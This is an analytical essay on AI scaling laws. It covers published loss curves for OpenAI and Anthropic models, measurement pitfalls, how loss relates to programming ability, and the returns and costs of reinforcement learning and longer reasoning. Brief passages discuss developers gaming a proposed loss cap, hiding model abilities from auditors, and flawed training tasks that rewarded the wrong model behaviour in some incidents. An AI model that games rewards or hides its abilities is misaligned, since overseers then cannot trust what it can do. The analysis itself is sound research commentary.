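Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied for the company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the losses of Claude models since the first one. He calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but argues that it would be a poor basis for limiting development. 机器之心 lists the following values from his chart.

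| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 |

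In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Claude's loss of 0.24 therefore does not mean that it is better at prediction than an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.76.

Both curves have a flat stretch in 2024 and early 2025. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet have almost the same loss as one another, and so do GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The list has no entry for Claude 3.5 Opus, so it does not show whether SemiAnalysis was right about that model.

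The two curves differ more in 2026. 机器之心's own figures show a milder change in the Claude curve that year than the sharp downward turn it describes. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by 0.013 in five to seven months, or 0.022 to 0.031 a year, which is at most about one and a half times as fast. If the November internal model replaces Fable 5.2, the recent pace is 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier one. OpenAI's speed-up was about sevenfold. The speed-ups can be compared even though the curves use different units, because the ratio of two slopes on the same curve does not depend on the units or on where the floor lies.

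Including the internal models makes the recent pace look faster than it was. The older models are dated by their release, which can be many months after training. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. The unreleased Claude models are dated without this delay. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2, which it released later. A consistent comparison would use the date each model finished training.

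The listed values also have a 14-month gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. The loss fell by 0.029 in that time, and an unknown part of the fall may have come in late 2025. In that case, Anthropic's decline could have started before OpenAI's and been more gradual.

### Could the measurements be misleading?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, according to thezvi, who doubts it but considers it possible. OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out text is small, thezvi notes. Such an artefact could arise in several ways, some of which would exaggerate the plateau and others the fall.

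A change of tokenizer may explain part of the apparent plateau. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o uses o200k, which has about twice as many. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens and a higher loss per token, and it is unclear whether the published losses correct for this. If they do not, and o200k needed 5% fewer tokens for the test set, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would correspond to 0.96 per o200k token. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would then be about 0.05 nats instead of 0.006.

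The same change cannot explain why the loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to o3, or why it fell in 2026. A new tokenizer could lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 without better prediction only if it split the text into almost 20% more tokens, but developers have tended to move towards larger vocabularies and fewer tokens.

A small test set makes the measured loss uncertain, since a few unusual files can raise or lower the average. The differences between models are more reliable because every model is tested on the same files. If one unusual file adds 0.02 nats to every model's loss, the differences stay the same. Random error would also tend to scatter the results in both directions, so it is unlikely to explain a sustained fall of 0.14 nats.

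A more serious possibility is overlap between the test set and the training data. If a later model had memorised 15% of the test tokens and predicted the rest no better than o3, its loss would fall from 0.90 to about 0.77, which would account for nearly the whole decline to GPT-6.2 Astra. A few leaked files make a bigger difference in a small test set than in a large one. Holding out the test set is meant to prevent such overlap, and there is no sign of it here. But a company's code contains many near-copies and follows shared conventions, so keeping the exact files out of the training data may not be enough.

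The best check on this comes from Microsoft, whose model MAI-2 Base has a loss of 0.819 on the same text with the same tokenizer. thezvi quotes Suleyman as placing it close to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models. A second company has thus reached a loss far below OpenAI's plateau. If leaked code explained the decline, Microsoft's training data would probably have to contain a similar leak. The check is not fully independent, because Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test set, but it makes a real improvement the more likely explanation.

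The mix of training data is harder to rule out as a cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on public datasets from different years. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on one fixed dataset, because that loss would depend on how closely each model's training data resembled the dataset. OpenAI's series compares several years of models by their loss on a single body of code. If OpenAI trained its later models on a larger share of code, their loss on this test would fall even if they were no better at predicting other text.

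Pachocki accepts this point for older models. He says in a footnote that GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on such different material that their loss on code would be a poor guide to their general ability. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as a typical source of gains in pre-training. A change in that share would distort the series as evidence about general intelligence. It matters less for a claim about programming, because a model that predicts unfamiliar code better after training on more code has learned something relevant.

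Training methods can also affect the loss without affecting the finished product equally. 机器之心 reports two of Kaplan's examples: changing how developers lower the learning rate at the end of training, and using an objective other than plain next-token prediction. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable.

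They worry that companies would use subtler versions of this trick to get around a limit on loss. OpenAI had no such limit when it trained the models in its series, so deliberate manipulation is unlikely to explain the plateau. But an ordinary change of method could have the same effect. If OpenAI measured some of its 2024 and 2025 base models before fully lowering the learning rate, the loss curve would look flatter than it was.

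### What the missing compute figures leave open

Testing a scaling law requires knowing the training compute for each model, however accurately the losses are measured. OpenAI plots its losses against release dates, and Pachocki's text gives no training compute for any model. Raschka says he would still love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has disclosed only an upper bound on training compute for most of its 2026 models.

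A scaling law does not include time. If a company kept its training runs the same size, its loss would stay flat over time, and a better method or better data could then lower it without more compute. So neither the plateau in OpenAI's loss nor the rapid decline in 2026 shows whether the law holds.

Pachocki attributes the 2026 decline mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. He says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. By his account, OpenAI both used more compute and found ways to reach a lower loss with the same amount of compute. Without compute figures, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

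The compute also cannot be calculated from the losses, because the floor is unknown. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know how much of its test set is inherently unpredictable, and the internal model shows only that the floor is below 0.732. If the floor is 0.5, the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra removed 35% of the reducible loss. If it is 0.7, the fall removed 70%. Under the published Chinchilla formula, where a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, a 35% reduction would take about 18 times the compute and a 70% reduction almost 3,000 times. These figures illustrate how much the result depends on the floor. They are not estimates of the compute OpenAI used, because the formula was fitted to other text and the calculation assumes no change of method.

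The unknown floor will also make any future plateau hard to interpret. Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow as models approach the floor, while each small reduction in loss brings a larger gain in intelligence. A flattening curve could mean that a company has stopped scaling up, that its methods have stopped improving, or that the test set has little predictable structure left to learn.

A shared test set would help with comparisons between companies, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build one fairly easily. Suleyman suggests that companies report bits per byte. To test the scaling law itself, a company would have to publish the losses and absolute training compute of a family of models trained by the same method, from small ones up to its largest. OpenAI withheld this information in 2023.

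## Does lower loss make a model better at programming?

Even an accurate scaling law forecasts only how well a model will predict text. The argument for continued progress also depends on better text predictors being better programmers. This assumption holds well among models of different sizes trained in the same way, but it often fails among models that were trained differently after pre-training, as nearly all commercial models are.

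### Codex and GPT-4

The earliest direct evidence comes from Codex, the OpenAI models behind the first version of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters further on Python code from GitHub. They then measured the loss on GitHub code they had held out, and found a power law:

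$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N}{5.92\times10^{7}}\right)^{-0.13}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding. Increasing $N$ tenfold cuts the loss on code by 26%, compared with 16% for web text in OpenAI's 2020 scaling law.

They also wrote HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, and tested the models on it. The table shows each model's pass rate beside the loss the formula gives for its size.

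| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1.23 | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 85 million | 0.95 | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 0.81 | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| 679 million | 0.73 | 16.2% | 41.0% |
| 2.5 billion | 0.61 | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 0.50 | 28.8% | 72.3% |

Pass@1 rises steadily as the loss falls. For the four largest models, it is within 0.3 percentage points of $e^{-2.5L}$, so in this family the loss almost determines pass@1. The formula is less accurate for the smallest model, where it gives 4.6% and the true figure is 2.0%. The number 2.5 was also chosen to fit known results, which is much easier than predicting new ones.

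OpenAI attempted a real prediction with GPT-4. According to its GPT-4 Technical Report, the company registered forecasts of the model's HumanEval results before training finished, using smaller models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It fitted this relation:

$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln \text{pass rate}(C)\right]=\alpha C^{-k}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants, and the left-hand side is an average over a set of problems $P$. Because of the logarithm, this average gives more weight than the usual benchmark score to problems the model rarely solves. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its ordinary pass rate is 50%, but the average of the two negative logarithms is 1.20, which corresponds to a pass rate of 30%.

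OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

OpenAI's forecast used only problems that every small model in the fit had solved at least once, which left out the hardest ones. The fit uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined when a model has no successes, and a model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts will usually need about that many attempts to produce one. The GPT-4 result is good evidence that developers can predict how much more reliable a larger model will be on problems that small models occasionally solve, but it is little evidence of when a model will first solve a problem that small models never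 do.

### From compute to loss to task scores

The GPT-4 forecast predicted pass rate directly from compute. Other researchers first use a scaling law to predict a larger model's loss from its compute, then use a separate curve to convert that loss into a task score. They can fit the second curve to data from models of many sizes, because loss reflects much of what differs between them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models with the same pre-training loss tended to perform equally well, even when they differed in size and amount of training text.

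In the best cases, the score is a simple function of the loss, such as

$$y=a\,e^{cL}+b$$

where $y$ is the score, $L$ is the loss on held-out text, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to small models.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used a version of the method to forecast its largest Llama 3 model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta first related training compute to the loss on the correct answers. It then related that loss to accuracy by fitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. The forecast extrapolated over a ten-thousandfold range of compute and only slightly underestimated the final model's accuracy.

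Meta's fit included older and stronger Llama 2 models, which helped to locate the upper part of the curve. Without such models, a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate. Suppose the true pass rate on a coding task is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{30(L-0.8)}}$$

A model with a loss of 0.99 would solve 0.3% of the problems, and one with a loss of 0.91 would solve 3.6%. At a loss of 0.76, an exponential curve through those two points predicts a pass rate of about 300%, and a straight line predicts about 10%. Both fit the early results, but the true pass rate is 77%.

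Accuracy on multiple-choice tasks also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, and the first is correct. A larger model gives them 0.35, 0.38, 0.15 and 0.12. The loss on the correct answer falls from 1.20 to 1.05, but the larger model picks the second option, which is wrong. Programming tasks have no list of options, but a model can similarly become better at predicting the code people usually write while becoming more confident in a common mistake.

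Outsiders can rarely use the two-step method with loss because companies keep most losses secret. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to forecast the scores of models that act as agents. Its two-step methods replaced loss with public measures, such as a model's rating from human comparisons of its answers or a single number that captures most of the variation across benchmarks. These measures are taken from the finished model, so they include the effects of later training, which loss leaves out.

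### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If abilities appear without warning, we can't use small models to predict which abilities a lower loss will bring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion.

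Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has 20 steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 12% of such tasks. At 95% per step it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Raising per-step accuracy by only nine percentage points therefore raises the score almost sevenfold.

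"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, instead of marking it right or wrong. Under the new scoring, the sudden rise in performance became a smooth improvement as models grew. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

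The 20-step example also shows why OpenAI took logarithms. The logarithm turns a product of 20 success rates into a sum, so the negative logarithm of the overall pass rate is 20 times that of a single step's success rate. It falls from 2.11 to 1.03 to 0.20 as per-step success rises from 90% to 95% to 99%. If the error at each step follows a power law in compute, so does the negative logarithm, even while the pass rate itself jumps.

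For software, though, the jump matters in practice even if it comes from the scoring. A customer who needs a working program gets little from one with 18 of 20 steps correct. The smooth curve is useful mainly to forecasters, who can use it to measure progress before the model produces many complete solutions.

The assumption that errors are independent and permanent is also too simple for programming. A model in a harness can run its code, read the error message and try again. If a model that gets 90% of steps right noticed and fixed half of its mistakes, its success rate would rise to 95% per step, and it would complete 36% of the tasks instead of 12%. Its loss would not change, because the base model would be the same.

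Other evidence suggests that the scoring method does not explain every threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and tracked their scores as loss fell. On some tasks, models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell below roughly the same value, and then they improved. The pattern remained under scoring that gives partial credit. This supports a link between loss and ability, but a forecaster could not have located the threshold from models whose loss was still above it.

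Pachocki makes a similar claim about much larger models in his essay for OpenAI. On the company's code test set, he associates fluent conversation with a loss of about 0.99 and productive chain-of-thought reasoning with about 0.91. He says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He says he does not know what those abilities will be, and that nobody could be sure in advance which ones would appear at the earlier levels.

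thezvi accepts that the mathematical results and the lower loss arrived together but questions whether one caused the other, since many things about the models were improving at the same time. OpenAI's new models also had newer reinforcement learning, among other changes. To test Pachocki's claim, a developer would have to give base models with different losses the same later training and compare the results. His list of thresholds describes what happened to one company's models, and it is weak evidence about what the next drop in loss will do for programming.

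### How often can researchers predict task scores?

Lourie and colleagues tested the two-step method's conversion from loss to scores using results from Gadre and others (2024), who had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly as loss fell, in a way that a simple formula can capture. On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, varied too much, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

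The choice of held-out text could reverse a conclusion. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on a web collection called C4, models trained on another web collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve sooner on one question-answering task than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on source code in 100 programming languages, the order flipped, even though the models' answers were the same.

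They also compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second set of experiments, which used 200 saved versions of models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Three tasks showed clearly different trends in the two sets. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one set and improved smoothly in the other. A reading test showed no trend in the second set because the models' losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one.

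The 39% figure doesn't measure how often lower loss helps, because a task on which scores rise abruptly counts as unpredictable even though the better models do much better on it. The models were also small, and small models score near chance on many tasks, which makes the results noisy. Gadre and colleagues had forecast an average over many tasks, where much of this noise cancels out. The 39% result does count against assuming that scores on any particular task will improve predictably as loss falls, so a company that wants to forecast scores on a particular coding benchmark first needs to establish how they relate to loss.

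In a much larger study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a more regular pattern in the best scores that developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, whatever later training they used. They combined about 5,000 existing results with more than 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid to the score that 98% of models with similar compute did not exceed. They estimate that with $10^{24}$ FLOP of pre-training compute, a developer can reach 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

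To see whether such limits last, the researchers divided the models into four periods, fitted the curve on one period and tested it on the next. If the limit had not moved, 2% of the newer models should have exceeded it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of that. On hard mathematics, and to a smaller extent on following instructions, more of the newer models beat the old limit than expected, which means developers had learned to get more from the same pre-training compute.

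This test was easier than forecasting a much larger model's scores, because Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only where their compute overlapped. They tested whether the relation held over time, not at new scales. Even a constant limit that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 percentage points on later models, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. The study also relates scores to compute, not loss, and none of its six benchmarks tests programming.

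Its mathematics results are probably the best guide to what it would have found for code. Base models scored close to the best models with later training on a broad knowledge test, but well below them on hard mathematics. Mathematics and programming both suit reinforcement learning because they require many correct steps and have answers that a computer can check. If programming follows the same pattern, a base model's loss doesn't predict much of the finished model's programming skill.

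### Similar loss, different ability

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models give the clearest examples. In a December 2026 post, Kaplan compared the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic had published with scores on an internal Anthropic index of general ability. The scores below come from reports on his post in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and IT之家.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
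| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher on the index than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan points out that a rule that stopped models below a certain loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

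The index is a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It builds on Epoch AI's public index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives the kind of formula involved. The probability that a model answers question $j$ correctly is

$$p_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With $a_j=1$, a model one unit stronger has a 73% chance. A computer finds the values that best explain all the results, and Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

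According to the overview *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones. Outsiders can't check which tasks it includes. If it heavily weights tasks that reward long reasoning, it favours o1 and o3 over GPT-4.5. But without other evidence, a 22-point gap is too large to attribute to that weighting alone, and the three Claude models, all from one company, show the same pattern.

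Kaplan's numbers also give some support to a link between loss and ability. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, which both answer without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, the loss fell by 0.028 nats and the index rose by 10 points. Some of that gain may have come from improvements in later training, since GPT-4.5 is nine months newer. Still, the comparison suggests that a better base model helps when later training is similar in style, while reasoning training can help even more.

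A general index measures programming only indirectly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score on Epoch AI's index, 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Astra's record is in mathematics, where it scores 170. OpenAI measures its loss on code, yet Lee and Pachocki both see mathematics as the field where its recent models stand out.

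GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on two programming benchmarks, as its lower loss would suggest, but whether it beat o3-mini, a small reasoning model, depended on the kind of programming. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) gives scores on SWE-bench Verified of 38% for GPT-4.5, 31% for GPT-4o and 61% for o3-mini. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, GPT-4.5 scored 33%, GPT-4o 23% and o3-mini 11%.

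The timing of the gains in those years also counts against lower loss as their main explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Loss was flat across OpenAI's main models at the time. thezvi concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training.

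### What reinforcement learning changes

Predicting code is a different goal from writing correct code. Public code contains bugs, so a model that predicts it well must also predict the bugs. If a file begins with careless code, the most likely continuation is more careless code. Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code than it could have when its prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the instructions asked for correct code. The gap grew with model size, so on this measure the models with lower loss were further from doing what the user wanted.

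Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards code that passes tests. Suppose a base model solves a type of problem in 5% of attempts. In 64 attempts, it has a 96% chance of at least one success for the training to reinforce, and after many rounds it might solve the problem in 60% of attempts. The base model's loss stays the same, because developers measured it before this training began. The trained model's loss on ordinary code could rise, because it assigns less probability to the mistakes that ordinary programmers make.

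The Codex results show how much room there can be for such gains. The largest model solved 29% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt and 72% with a hundred, so it could already solve many of the problems, but not reliably. Further training on correct, self-contained functions raised its one-attempt score to 38%.

These numbers fit Pachocki's view that later training is elicitation. If he is right, scores can rise for a while without lower loss, but how far loss falls will limit skill in the long run.

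Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new solutions in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with many attempts, which suggests that training had made known solutions more frequent without adding new ones. In *ProRL*, however, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

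The disagreement may be partly about amounts of training. A base model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter tasks raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the whole task about 36% of the time. This could be called elicitation, because the model could already do every step, but for a user it is a new ability. Calling an ability "latent" predicts little unless we specify how many attempts the model is allowed.

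Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how far reinforcement learning can improve a fixed base model. Both accept that loss is informative about base models but misses some later gains; they differ on how much it misses. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, models could keep getting better at programming for some time even if loss stopped falling. If Pachocki is right about where new abilities come from, those gains would eventually run out.

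Companies could also weaken the relation between loss and skill if they had a reason to. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技, he says developers could adjust their training to raise the measured loss without making the model worse, at almost no cost. IT之家 reports that he cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people treat it as a target. Larsen and colleagues think auditors might catch such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training a model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They add that it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a company has an ordinary technical reason for the change.

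A cap on pre-training could also weaken the link between loss and programming ability, even without deception. Kaplan expects companies facing a cap to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a flawed training task can reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Under a cap, the most capable programming models could come from companies whose published losses had stopped falling.

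## What does each further gain cost?

A scaling law predicts loss from compute, so how fast loss falls depends on how fast developers can increase compute. Early in 2025 Toby Ord quoted estimates from Epoch AI that the compute in leading training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together they multiply "effective compute" by about 12 a year. Under the published Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss requires a hundredfold increase in effective compute, which takes 22 months at that pace. If training runs stopped growing and only the algorithms improved, it would take just over four years.

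### Toby Ord's reading of the charts

Ord argues that the straight lines on scaling charts make it hard to see how poor the returns on compute are. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much training compute as the model before, and in most fields a project that needed 70 times the resources for each visible improvement would look like a failure. In his view, better algorithms do not change this, because they reduce the compute needed for every step by the same factor, so each step still needs the same multiple of the compute used for the last one.

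In October 2025 Ord turned to reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI had launched o1, its first reasoning model, with two charts of its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One plotted the score against the compute spent on RL, and the other against the compute spent on answering (inference). OpenAI had removed the numbers from both horizontal axes, but the axes were logarithmic, and Ord could tell that each covered roughly a hundredfold range. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

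The RL line is therefore about half as steep, and because the compute axis is logarithmic, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute, but about 10,000 times as much RL compute. The second figure is a rule of thumb, and the two readings taken literally give a figure closer to 4,000. A chart from the launch of o3 fits the higher figure better. It shows the score on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in RL compute.

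The early gains from RL nonetheless took little extra compute, because companies started with so little RL. Suppose RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training. Ten times more RL then raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the compute used for pre-training, an increase of 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of its model Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pre-training.

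Ord also estimated how much more RL it would take to match the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 using RL alone. That jump took roughly 100 times more pre-training. Others had estimated that 100 times more training improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference, which is three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so it would need six, or a million times more RL. For Grok 4, which was trained on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), that would mean replacing each GPU with five new data centres.

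Every step in that reasoning is rough. The 10,000-fold figure comes from one company's results on one kind of mathematics test, and the size of a percentage gain depends on the test, since the same training might move a much harder one from 0% to 5%. For programming, Ord notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on SWE-bench. This fits his rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL, but OpenAI has not said how much it had. The general pattern, in which multiplying the training by a given factor brings the same gain each time, is less controversial. Microsoft AI presents it as an achievement, describing its RL framework as "optimized for sustained log-linear climbs".

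Ord's wider conclusion was that pre-training had stalled, cheap RL was nearly used up, and companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. The 2026 fall in the loss of OpenAI's models is evidence against the claim about pre-training, but it may not be repeatable. A forum commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and suggests that it then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing capacity within a few months. gw treats this as the default hypothesis, not an established fact. If gw is right, the next drop of the same size will need new computing capacity and new ideas.

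### Curves with a ceiling

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on Ord's charts has to bend somewhere. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied where in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. Instead of a power law they fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate before RL, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

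For example, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 80%, with $B=1$, would score 25% at a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 50% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and 75% at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$. A researcher with those three points would draw a straight line and expect about 99% after the next tenfold increase, but the curve gives 79%.

Khatri and colleagues found that training recipes differ in how high a model's performance can go, but many of the details engineers adjust change only how quickly a model approaches that ceiling. With a stable recipe, they could predict the results of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its early part. A developer can therefore find out with fairly little compute that a recipe is about to stop improving the model, but can't tell from that recipe's curve how high the next one will reach.

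### What longer reasoning buys

Training is a one-off cost, but users pay for longer reasoning every time they ask for it. Most leading models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, publishes both models' scores and their costs. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, from October 2026, combines nine evaluations, and coding makes up a quarter of the total.

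| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, but costs about ten times as much. The gain from raising effort is larger on this version of the index than on the last. Between low and max effort, it grew from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. One likely reason is that the new tests are harder, so long reasoning helps more.

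The table also shows that a buyer who moves from GPT-6.1 Sol to Opus 5.5 at full effort pays about eight times as much for three more points. These prices include whatever margin each company charges, so they don't measure compute.

Some large customers are already struggling with the cost. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Uber used up a year's AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Under that cap, an employee could run about 150 of Artificial Analysis's tasks a month on Opus 5.5 at full effort, or nearly 1,200 on GPT-6.1 Sol.

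### The same result for less

The strongest reply to Ord is that the price of a given score falls over time. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort on its index, and that running the full set of tests cost about $1,200 instead of $4,800. In July, it put GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind Claude Fable 5, at $1.04 per task instead of $2.75. Both comparisons are between rival models on sale at the same time, so they show how much cheaper a given score can be, but not how fast its price falls. Record scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, come closer to showing the fall over time. Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record with 84.6% at $13.62 per task until GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87.

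The price of reaching a fixed score can fall while the price of reaching the best score rises. Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task in July, and its successor, Fable 5.1, cost $13.04 in October, though the tasks had changed in between. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 had raised the top score from 58 to 65 by November, but doesn't give its cost.

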